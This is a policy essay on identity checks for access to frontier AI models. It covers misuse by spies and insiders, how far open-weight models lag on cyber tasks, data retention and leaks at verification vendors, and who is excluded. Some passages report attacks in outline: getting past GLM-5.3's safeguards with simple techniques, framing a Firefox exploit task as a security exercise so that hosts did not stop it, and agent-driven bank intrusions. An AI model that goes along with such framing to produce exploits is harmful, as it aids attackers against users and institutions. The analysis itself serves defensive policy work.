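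A state can pay $50 for an account or issue a genuine passport in a false name. It may also steal identities in bulk. A Russian espionage operation that used Claude took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies. Stolen details like these would pass a check against official records, though a face match would still be an obstacle. Anthropic doesn't report that the spies used the records to open accounts.

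Insiders with a real name, employer and project are the hardest to stop with identity checks. One researcher in a country barred from using Claude, who seemed to work at a credible institution, exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. An ID check might have revealed the country, but a colleague doing the same work in a permitted country would have passed. Anthropic does not allege that the researcher meant any harm.

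An insider may not know what the work is for. The Soviet biological weapons program, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. They could have honestly answered every question about their identity, employer and purpose.

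## What do checks achieve when strong models can be downloaded?

An identity check can keep someone from using Claude or ChatGPT without preventing harm, because that person may download another model instead. The marginal value of a check is the harm that the people it stops would have done with the restricted model, minus the harm they do with the next best tool. The check keeps most of its value if that tool is much weaker, but achieves almost nothing if the tool is just as good and easy to get.

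In the earlier invented example, a basic check for everyone prevents $20 million of harm a year and costs $9 million. Suppose 70% of the offenders it blocks switch to an open-weight model and do just as much harm with it. The check then prevents only $6 million of harm a year, less than it costs.

More generally, if a share *s* of the offenders switch to a tool that lets them do a fraction *e* of the harm they would have done, the check prevents $20 million × (1 − *s* × *e*). It breaks even when *s* × *e* is 0.55. The table's last column shows the cheaper check from the same example, which applies only to risky requests and costs $0.9 million.

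| What the offenders do | Harm prevented | Net result, check for everyone | Net result, check for risky requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None switch | $20 million | +$11 million | +$19.1 million |
| 70% switch and do half as much harm | $13 million | +$4 million | +$12.1 million |
| 70% switch and do equal harm | $6 million | −$3 million | +$5.1 million |
| 95% switch and do equal harm | $1 million | −$8 million | +$0.1 million |

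Downloadable models therefore weaken the case for checking everyone much sooner than the case for checking a few risky uses. A check can also backfire by driving an offender away from a hosted model, whose provider might have noticed and banned them, to a model on their own computer that nobody monitors.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model in early December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on December 3, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every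 day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4.

The gap in cybersecurity looks wider. The research group Epoch AI combines cybersecurity test results into a single score. The open-weight model with the highest score is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

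The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in the summer, before GLM-5.3 came out. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the 32-step attack. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

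How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one public cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, ran that comparison itself, and Fable's filters, which block much cybersecurity work, may have lowered its score.

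The only estimate for biology is rough. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields, so the six- or seven-month gap that Epoch AI measured may not hold for biology.

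### What a gap in months leaves out

A test score measures what a model can do once someone has set it up properly, which can be difficult. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home graphics card has, so most people would have to rent chips or use a hosting service. But models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

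Attackers also need skill and tools. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Mozilla publishes fixes for security flaws before the fixes reach users, and the model worked out from each fix how to exploit the flaw. It built web pages that could steal a file from any visitor, and succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But the researchers had spent more than $100,000 in total, including on preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed. An amateur with $1,000 could not simply have repeated their work, although it would be much easier if someone published the tools.

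In biology, the offender would also need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, none of which comes with the weights.

Other differences make an open model more useful to an offender than its score suggests. Anyone who runs their own copy avoids a hosted provider's filters, monitoring and bans. The copy keeps its trained tendency to refuse, but further training can often remove it, and sometimes that isn't necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

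Offenders can also avoid the hardware problem by paying a hosting service, and some services don't ask for ID. In principle, a host can monitor what its customers do. But when Ament and colleagues told hosted copies of GLM-5.3 that the Firefox attack was a security exercise, none of the providers, including Z.ai, stopped them.

Price can matter more than capability for someone who wants to attack many targets. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

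### Buying time for defenders

A check may be worthwhile even if an equally good open model is certain to arrive, because defenders can fix flaws in the meantime. AISI calls this "preparation time."

Suppose a new model would let attackers do $10 million of damage in its first month. Defenders who have the same model fix a tenth of the original flaws each month, so the possible damage falls by $1 million a month. If everyone gets the model at once, the damage adds up to $55 million. If only defenders have it for the first five months, attackers start when half the flaws are gone, and the damage comes to $15 million. The delay prevents $40 million of damage, nearly three-quarters of the total, because the possible damage is greatest in the first months.

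That result assumes that restricting the model doesn't slow the defenders. If most of them can't get access either, and they fix flaws at half the speed until the open model arrives, the damage rises to $32 million and the delay prevents only $23 million. This favors verifying applicants over choosing a short list of partners, because verification lets a provider admit more defenders without also admitting attackers.

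The best real example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected defenders could use from April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly capable of building attacks, came out in August, so the defenders had a head start of more than four months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, because it sells restricted access and competes with Z.ai. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help an attacker. Firefox now ships updates every week, but the attacks took less than two days to build.

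### What attackers used

South Korean officials believe someone used AI agents to break into several of the country's financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, including Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank (Smalley, 2026). President Lee Jae Myung said AI has made it possible to hack easily "even without specialized skills."

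*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes an attacker's use of ARTEX, a Chinese program for testing a system's defenses. ARTEX's code was free to download at the time, but the program needs a language model to direct it. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, probably through a reseller, according to CrowdStrike's findings as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026).

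The attacker also used Claude Code, but that doesn't prove that a Claude model carried out any of the attacks, because the program can send instructions to other companies' models. In some sessions the attacker connected it to GLM-5.3 and to xAI's Grok 4.6. It is unclear which model ran the other sessions. Avis (2026) writes in *Papers at the Front Door* that the attacker asked Claude to find Telegram groups where they could sell the stolen data. That request needs no special hacking ability, and many other models could have helped with it.

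A stricter check at Anthropic would therefore probably have made little difference to the break-ins. But the attacker apparently paid for access to DeepSeek's model rather than running it on their own hardware, so a reseller could have asked who they were. The case is better evidence that checks are weak when they leave out resellers than that downloading itself is dangerous.

Avis argues that an identity register wouldn't have helped investigators, because CrowdStrike traced the attacker through files the attacker had left open on the internet. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. A more careful attacker would have left fewer clues, and a record of a verified account might then have helped.

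ARTEX's developer stopped releasing the agent's code after the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Anyone who already had a copy could keep it. Later that month, CrowdStrike reported that an espionage group had also used ARTEX, together with DeepSeek and another commercial model, against several high-value targets (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*).

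### Futile, temporary or incomplete?

Some commentators conclude that restricting access is pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that powerful hacking capabilities could no longer be kept from malicious people. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* points out that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so criminals could gain more from a private AI agent that helps with many tasks than from a restricted model that excels at one. The South Korean attacks fit Saxe's argument. But Uren was probably too early about the most advanced work. AISI cautioned in July that its results didn't show whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview had made, and GLM-5.3 appeared only in August.

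A more moderate view is that checks matter only for capabilities that no open model has yet. A provider that took this view would drop a check once a downloadable model could do the same work about as well and as cheaply, and apply it to the newest capabilities instead. The disagreement is then over how much it helps to restrict a capability until open models catch up. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that even if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine," with more attacks but no new kind of disaster. He pointed to the lack of visible damage more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it. GLM-5.3's release is an imperfect test of his claim because defenders had by then spent months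 using Mythos to fix flaws, and the same release in April might have done more damage.

Others want limits on open releases as well. Z.ai adopted a mild version when it gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By comparison, Mythos's first users had months. A longer delay would give defenders more time, but only those Z.ai had chosen. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but as critics told the journalists Baptista and Chen, such safeguards are harder to enforce after a download. The company argues that small security teams and open-source developers need these tools too, and shouldn't have to depend on a few closed-model companies.

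A government could also forbid the release of the most dangerous weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban that applied only to American developers would have had little effect on attackers, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Even in December, an attacker who couldn't get Amazon's Ergo could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead of it.

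## What happens to the identity documents and face scans?

People who run a downloaded model don't have to verify their identity. When users verify their identity with Anthropic, the vendor Persona holds the images of their ID and face, while Anthropic holds their conversations. The harm a leak or a court order could do depends on what each company keeps and for how long.

### From the camera to the vendor

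Besides an ID and a selfie, Persona may collect a user's IP address, previous addresses, marital status and public social media data for an identity check (*Processor Privacy Policy*, 2026). It may also compare the user's details with the records of credit bureaus, phone companies and government registries. Anthropic says it asks only for the minimum it needs, but doesn't specify which of these lookups it has ordered. Persona may use Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and MongoDB to process the face scans.

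Anthropic is the data controller, so it decides how Persona uses the data and how long Persona keeps it. Persona is the processor and follows Anthropic's instructions. A user who wants Persona to delete a passport image therefore has to ask Anthropic, or use a Persona web form that may pass the request on.

Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, but its staff can open them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy* confirms that a client can usually access what users submit.

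Developers have described going through Persona for OpenAI's identity checks, though OpenAI's instructions don't name a vendor. One developer pointed out in the forum thread *We need to talk about org verification* that Persona lets its clients retrieve a user's ID record through an API. OpenAI could therefore probably obtain the IDs, but the post doesn't show that it does. For age checks, OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age prediction, not the ID or selfie.

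### How long the images last

Persona promises to destroy face scans from identity checks either when the check is complete or within three years of the user's last interaction with Persona, depending on what its client wants. It states no time limit for keeping images of the ID.

Some of Persona's clients publish much shorter retention limits. Cash App's *Biometric Privacy Policy* sets a 14-day limit for the biometric data that Persona holds for the payment app. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the ID or selfie from an age check within seven days.

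Anthropic's privacy policy gives no retention periods for IDs, selfies or face templates, as CyberInsider noted. In April and June 2026, Anthropic promised on its help page that Persona would delete the data within limits Anthropic had set, according to the copies in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Anthropic has since removed that promise from the page. Its contract with Persona may still contain the limits, but users can't check.

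OpenAI is also vague about identity checks. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says the company keeps personal data only as long as it needs to, and may keep data from banned accounts longer to prevent abuse. TechStory reported that OpenAI's public policies typically limit storage of biometric data to one year, while researchers who had found some of Persona's code said the code allowed three years, and possibly permanent storage of IDs. Both could be true if three years is the most the software allows and OpenAI has chosen a shorter limit.

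These are the companies' own descriptions. Outsiders can read the policies, but they can't see whether Persona deletes a particular passport on time.

### Who can demand the data

Persona may release face scans in response to a court's warrant or subpoena. Anthropic says on its help page that it shares verification data beyond its fraud prevention partners only when valid legal process requires it. Its privacy policy is broader, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy lets Anthropic give personal data, with no exception for verification data, to authorities or other third parties when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, detect fraud or enforce its terms.

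OpenAI's European policy allows it to share personal data with authorities, "industry peers" and others if it decides, "in our sole discretion," that someone has broken its terms. That could help companies warn each other about attackers, but it also means OpenAI can share a user's data without a court order.

US courts can generally require a company to hand over records it controls, even if a contractor stores them, so an order against Anthropic could cover the images stored at Persona.

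### Why this data is unusually sensitive

Unlike a bank card or passport number, a face can't be replaced after a leak. Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that leaked license photos endanger people who are hiding from a violent partner or in witness protection. Image-matching software may still recognize them after they change their names. A leaked photo is more useful for identifying someone than a leaked face template, because any face recognition program can make its own template from a photo.

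An AI company can also link a user's identity to conversations about, for example, an illness, a divorce or an employer's secrets. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users let it train on them. When its systems flag a conversation, Anthropic removes the user ID before using the text to train its safety systems, but it may reconnect the ID to the conversation to enforce its rules.

Keeping the images and the conversations at separate companies gives some protection. A thief who broke into Persona might learn that someone had verified a Claude account, but would need Anthropic's records to find out what that person had asked. The separation is much weaker protection against a government that can demand records from both companies.

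### Leaks at companies that check IDs

The largest recent leak became public on September 1, 2026, when the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a dark web service was selling scans of more than 153 million driver's licenses from the US and Canada. He traced them to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. He compared the scans' timestamps with where the owners had been. His own license and his mother's were scanned seconds apart, and the two of them had handed their licenses to the same Hertz employee. Some records included infrared and ultraviolet images of the card.

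Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* that IDScan confirmed a breach on September 4, in a notice that it told search engines not to list. IDScan later told Illinois that the hackers had access from April 1 to September 2 and that 13 to 15 million people were affected, according to Whittaker (2026) in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. The sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year. Krebs's scan dated from June 2025, but this doesn't show which account is right, because IDScan could still have been storing the scan when the hackers arrived.

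The company hasn't explained how it arrived at 13 to 15 million people. Repeat visits could account for part of the difference from 153 million scans, but accounting for all of it would require an average of more than ten scans per person. The company also hasn't given a cause, though Whittaker sees a possible clue in IDScan's decision to restrict or shut down some of its APIs afterward.

Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) reports that IDScan was advertising its security certifications while its data leaked. This shows that such certifications are weak evidence of security, and Persona advertises them too. The article's conclusion that no ID check is safe goes too far, because a company can't lose images it has already deleted.

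Two earlier leaks had different causes. According to reports in June 2024, AU10TIX, which checked IDs for companies such as Uber and TikTok, had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year (Techdirt, *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached*, 2024). In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that a breach at a customer service contractor might have exposed ID photos from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Appeals help people who were wrongly rejected, but they also give more staff and systems access to the images.

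None of these three leaks is known to have involved IDs that people submitted for access to an AI model. Krebs did not name any AI provider among IDScan's clients.

### Persona's exposed code

The early 2026 findings about Persona are more relevant to AI users, but the accounts describe exposed code rather than stolen IDs. According to The Blaze, researchers found 53 megabytes of unprotected source maps from a version of Persona's system set up for government use. Source maps are files that let outsiders reconstruct a web application's readable code. The Next Web put the number of files at about 2,500. The researchers said the system could compare selfies with other faces and report suspicious activity to federal authorities. An anonymous summary on longform.social lists 269 checks, including a comparison with public figures.

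Code shows what software can do, but not which functions a particular client uses. For example, an AI company might not need the functions a bank might use to report suspicious customers to the government. Persona says that each client decides what information to require and whether people review it, and that Persona doesn't sell the data or train AI models on it. That explanation doesn't specify which checks OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI has used Persona to screen users against sanctions lists, so at least some of the screening goes beyond matching a face to an ID card. Another client, Discord, has stopped using Persona.

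### The law on face data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. This includes a face template made to match a selfie to an ID, but an ordinary photo doesn't automatically count. A company may process this data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. It also has to tell people how long it will keep their data or, if it can't, how it will decide. If a breach puts people at risk, the company normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, even when the breach happened at its vendor.

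Anthropic lists consent as one of its legal grounds for biometric checks. The GDPR requires that people be free to refuse consent, so a user who expects to lose their account for refusing could argue that they had no real choice. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it offered another way to pass, such as having trained staff compare the user's face with their ID photo without creating a face template.

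Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written notice and consent before a company scans someone's face. It also requires a public schedule for keeping and destroying the data, as the verification vendor Entrust (2024) explains in its notice. The company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Persona's three-year limit probably comes from this rule. But companies have some room to interpret "purpose". A check that only confirms a name serves its purpose within minutes, but if the check is also meant to keep banned users out, an AI company could argue that the purpose lasts much longer.

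People can sue under the Illinois act without waiting for a regulator, and damages range from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person generally count as one violation. A company that scanned 10,000 Illinois residents without proper consent could still owe at least $10 million.

Few people would hire a lawyer over $1,000, so these cases usually depend on class actions. Persona's terms for US residents include a class-action waiver that specifically covers facial scans. A court might have to decide whether someone who was only trying to use a chatbot had agreed to it. Lawsuits over stolen IDs can rest on other laws. IDScan faced four proposed class actions by September 7, less than a week after the first report (Abdullahi, 2026, *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach*).

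### Deleting the images sooner

Ping Identity, another vendor, deletes images 30 minutes after a check by default and offers a setting that doesn't keep them at all. But Krebs found more than two dozen vendors that store scanned IDs, often by default, and said that clients often have to pay more to prevent it (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). In November, six members of Congress urged verification companies to collect, share and store as little personal information as possible.

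Suppose an AI company has checked 10,000 people a day for at least three years. The table compares two thieves. One breaks in once and copies everything. The other has access for 150 days, about as long as IDScan says its hackers did, and copies each new image before the company deletes it.

| Images kept for | Stolen in a single visit | Stolen over 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | About 200 people's | 1.5 million people's |
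| 7 days | 70,000 | 1.57 million |
| 1 year | 3.65 million | 5.15 million |
| 3 years | 10.95 million | 12.45 million |

Fast deletion almost eliminates the damage from a single theft. It helps much less against an intruder who stays in the system, so the company still has to detect intruders. The main drawback of fast deletion is that rejected applicants who appeal may have to send their documents again, which seems minor.

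### Matching the face on the user's device

If the user's phone compared the selfie with the ID, the images would never have to leave the phone. The vendor would receive only the result and evidence that genuine software had produced it. This fits Arlazarov's (2026) recommendation in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* to reduce what third parties receive as well as what they store.

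Matching faces to identity documents on the user's phone is hard to secure because a fraudster controls their own phone and can try to make altered software report a match. The provider would have to rely on the phone's security hardware to detect this, which would exclude some older devices. It would still need to send some details off the phone to check them against the issuer's records. Phones already match faces locally when they unlock, but this only checks that the face matches one enrolled earlier and doesn't establish the person's identity.

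### Keeping only a yes or no

If an AI company recorded only that an account had passed verification, it could not recognize a banned user who came back or enforce a rule like OpenAI's limit of one account per person.

One solution is to store a scrambled version of the ID number, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of later applicants' numbers. An ordinary hash offers little protection because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a thief could hash all of them within minutes and look for matches. Mixing in a secret key, stored separately, prevents this unless the thief steals the key too. The method also fails when a banned person gets a new passport with a different number.

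### Accepting digital IDs

A mobile driver's license can reveal less than a plastic one. The issuing state signs the data cryptographically, and the holder can send only the fields a company needs, such as a name and date of birth without a home address. Some newer designs, called anonymous credentials, can prove a fact about the holder without revealing who they are. McConvey (2026) argues in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for privacy-preserving digital credentials.

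OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse digital IDs and give no reason on their help pages. OpenAI lists them with screenshots and scans, which suggests it refuses them because its check relies on photographing a document. A photo of a phone screen doesn't capture the cryptographic signature that makes a digital license trustworthy. To verify the signature, OpenAI would need a direct electronic connection to the user's ID app. It would also have to support the different systems that states and countries use, and keep the camera check for everyone without a digital ID.

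Persona's Wallet is a partial alternative that lets people save their details and reuse them. Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026) covers the Wallet separately because Persona, rather than its client, decides how to handle the data. Reusing one check could mean that fewer companies hold a copy of someone's passport, but it would make people more dependent on Persona.

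## Who is shut out by the checks?

Anthropic says an identity check for Claude typically takes less than five minutes, but honest people can fail it. They may live in a country the provider doesn't serve or have no document it accepts, or the software may wrongly reject their document or face. An organization may also be unable to show the registration, history or security controls that the provider requires.

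### Countries the providers don't serve

The table compares OpenAI's list of supported places for its API, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list for the Gemini API, as they stood between April and June 2026. All three leave out Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. The totals are estimates based on rounded recent population figures, and they include Hong Kong and Macau in China.

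| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries left out | Venezuela | Afghanistan, Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Venezuela, Yemen | Afghanistan, Myanmar |
| People living outside the list | 1.8 billion | 2.3 billion | 1.8 billion |
| The same, without China | 340 million | 850 million | 410 million |

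The table omits Kosovo, which only Google lists, and some small territories. Google lists New Caledonia and Réunion but not French Polynesia, which may be an oversight, since all three are French.

The restrictions keep far fewer people than this from a model they would otherwise use, since the totals include children and people without internet access, and China has strong models of its own. Still, Ethiopia and DR Congo alone have nearly 250 million people. OpenAI and Google serve both countries, so US law doesn't seem to be what keeps Anthropic out. Anthropic attributes its regional restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" but doesn't give reasons for each country.

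The restrictions also affect people in supported countries. OpenAI may block a developer for offering access in an unsupported place, so someone in Turkey whose app has users in Iran could lose their account. OpenAI also blocks people who pay with a card from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Travelers who used a device in an unsupported region may still get an error after they return home.

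### People without an accepted document

About 800 million people have no official ID, down from just over 1 billion in 2017, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. More than half are children whose births nobody registered, which leaves fewer than 400 million adults. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) reports that over 85% of people without ID live in low-income or lower-middle-income countries, and that 412 million of them live in Sub-Saharan Africa.

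About 80% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have an ID, compared with nearly all adults in most other regions. Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* lists eight African countries where fewer than 70% of adults have one, including Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda.

Men are significantly more likely than women to have an ID in 12 developing economies, and the gap in Niger is more than 20 percentage points. The 2021 edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* put the gap at 8 points for low-income countries as a group. An older survey, described in the World Bank's *Global ID Coverage by the Numbers*, found that 44% of women and 28% of men in the low-income countries it covered had no ID. The gap has probably narrowed since then, but the two surveys may not have covered the same countries.

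In countries with large gaps, 47% of women without an ID said they lived too far from a registration center, and 42% lacked the papers they needed to apply. Some of those papers are hard to get without an ID.

Many adults without any ID couldn't use a frontier model's API anyway, because they have no internet connection or payment card. About 41% of adults without ID say they can't buy a SIM card, so OpenAI's required phone check for a first API key would also exclude them. The number of people excluded only by an AI company's ID check is therefore much smaller than 400 million, but these surveys don't measure it.

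Others have an official document that the checks don't accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse digital IDs, so a Nigerian with only a digital copy of their national ID would fail both companies' checks. Turing, which recruits remote software developers, also rejects digital Nigerian IDs, along with voter cards, Indian tax cards and US green cards, according to its *Troubleshooting Failed ID Verification During Onboarding*.

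### Migrants and refugees

A migrant may hold genuine papers from an unsupported country. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked whether a Russian passport disqualifies someone regardless of where they live. OpenAI didn't answer in the thread. Another user pointed out that Persona has a category for Russian internal passports, so it may be able to read them. But OpenAI's current rules require an ID from a supported country, which appears to exclude Russian passports.

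If a Russian programmer moved to Armenia, which all three providers support, she might be able to pass OpenAI's check once she had an Armenian residence permit, since OpenAI accepts residence permits. However, OpenAI also requires that the ID come from "your country's government," and it is unclear from the rules which country that is for a migrant.

OpenAI will block a Russian who has moved abroad if she pays with her Russian bank card. Anthropic accepts IDs from "most countries" without listing them, so she can't tell in advance whether it will accept her passport. If she opened her Claude account before leaving Russia, Anthropic may ban her even after she passes the check, because it doesn't allow accounts created in unsupported locations.

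A refugee may be unable to ask their home government for a new passport. In some countries, refugees get their ID cards from the UN refugee agency, but the AI companies require a government document. According to the World Bank's 2021 data, foreigners could register for a national ID in at least 94 countries, but in many others a refugee may have to rely on other papers.

### Genuine documents that fail

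Even a person with the right document may fail the check, as Fatima and colleagues found in the US, and error rates can differ by skin tone, sex and age. Figures on failed checks in lower-income countries are harder to interpret because they often come from vendors and count honest people and fraudsters together.

Smile ID's *2026 Digital Identity Fraud in Africa Report* (2026) covers more than 200 million checks the company ran in Africa in 2025. Smile ID rejected 22% of them for suspected fraud, and 24% in East and Central Africa. About 60% of the East African rejections were for problems with the document, for example because someone had apparently altered the portrait or photographed a photocopy. Smile ID explains that many checks in Kenya and Uganda rely on photos of documents because businesses can't consistently compare a selfie with government records.

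Some of these rejected applicants were probably honest. A year earlier, Smile ID rejected 27% of checks in East Africa, mainly because of "outdated, inconsistent, and poor-quality identity documents," according to HapaKenya's *East Africa led in document fraud cases in 2024* (2025). That description fits a worn card or an old photo as well as a forgery.

Fraudsters who try repeatedly also push up the rejection rate. In one month of 2025, Smile ID traced more than 160,000 attempts to 100 faces. Those attempts equal about 1% of the roughly 17 million checks it runs in an average month, so this group alone can't explain the high rate.

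Verification can also fail when a person's ID and account are in different languages. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, Chenchaohsun, a solo developer, describes using a Taiwanese ID in Chinese to verify an OpenAI account in English. The system immediately reported an identity mismatch. Chenchaohsun suspected that the software couldn't match the two versions of the name, but OpenAI didn't confirm this. Chenchaohsun then changed the name on the account to match a passport but was not allowed to try again.

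### A freelancer in Uganda

Another invented example is a freelance developer in Uganda whose client wants an online shop with generated product pictures. All three providers support Uganda. She has a phone, a payment card and a physical national ID, which is more than many of her neighbors have. She applies to use OpenAI's image model, but the verification software rejects her ID because the portrait has faded.

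A developer who fails OpenAI's identity check can keep using the models she already has, but those don't produce the pictures her client needs. If she isn't offered a retry, she could use Google's API, which normally requires only a payment method. Her client could also pass OpenAI's check and give her an API key. The check would then have taken her time, and OpenAI would have a record of the client's identity but not of the person using the model. If the client doesn't want to show an ID, she may lose the job to a developer in another country who passed the check.

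### Restrictions that follow ownership

Some companies are ineligible because of their owners, even if they have offices in a supported country and their paperwork is in order. Anthropic's September 2025 rule excludes companies that are more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Anthropic argues that laws in countries such as China can force these owners to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. A subsidiary might also help its parent copy Claude through distillation.

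The ownership rule depends on who owns a person's employer, whereas the June 2026 order barred people by nationality. A Singaporean engineer at a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary can't use Claude for work, but the rule doesn't stop a Chinese engineer at a German company from doing so.

Indirect ownership makes the limit harder to apply. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a robotics startup. Multiplying the shares, as in FinCEN's example for banks, gives the Chinese company 36% of the startup, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the startup. Anthropic's rule also covers companies controlled from a barred jurisdiction through their ownership, so it probably excludes this startup.

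Read literally, the rule also excludes the Kenyan subsidiary of an Ethiopian company, because Anthropic doesn't offer its services in Ethiopia. Anthropic's stated reasons concern "authoritarian regions like China" and do little to explain this exclusion.

For its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over its access. A locally owned security firm could fail because of its government's powers, which it cannot change. Many governments, including that of the US, can force companies to hand over data, so Anthropic presumably also considers what a government would do with the access. Anthropic does not publish a list of the countries it considers too risky.

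### Small firms and independent researchers

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm in Nairobi registered eight months ago. Only one of its two testers has a certificate in offensive security. The firm wants to use Claude to write exploits, so it needs Red Team Access.

Without an accepted credential, the firm needs a registration at least a year old and two certified testers, and it meets neither requirement. It could wait four months and pay for another exam. Finding and reporting a software flaw might be quicker, because a recent credit in the CVE catalog counts as a credential regardless of the firm's size or age.

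In the meantime, the firm can apply for Defense Access, but it needs separate approval to use that access on clients' systems. The firm has to confirm six security commitments and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. A bank can assign these tasks to different departments, but at the Nairobi firm the same two people would do them between client visits.

Independent researchers have fewer options. Anthropic offers them only Defense Access and OpenAI only Daybreak Blue, and some people report being unable to get even that. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* (Alenezi), a Saudi bug bounty researcher describes repeatedly failing OpenAI's check with both a national ID and a passport. A South Korean user in the same thread failed more than 100 times to capture a usable image of a national ID. OpenAI's system would then no longer start a check, so the user couldn't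 submit a newly obtained passport. Both countries are on OpenAI's list.

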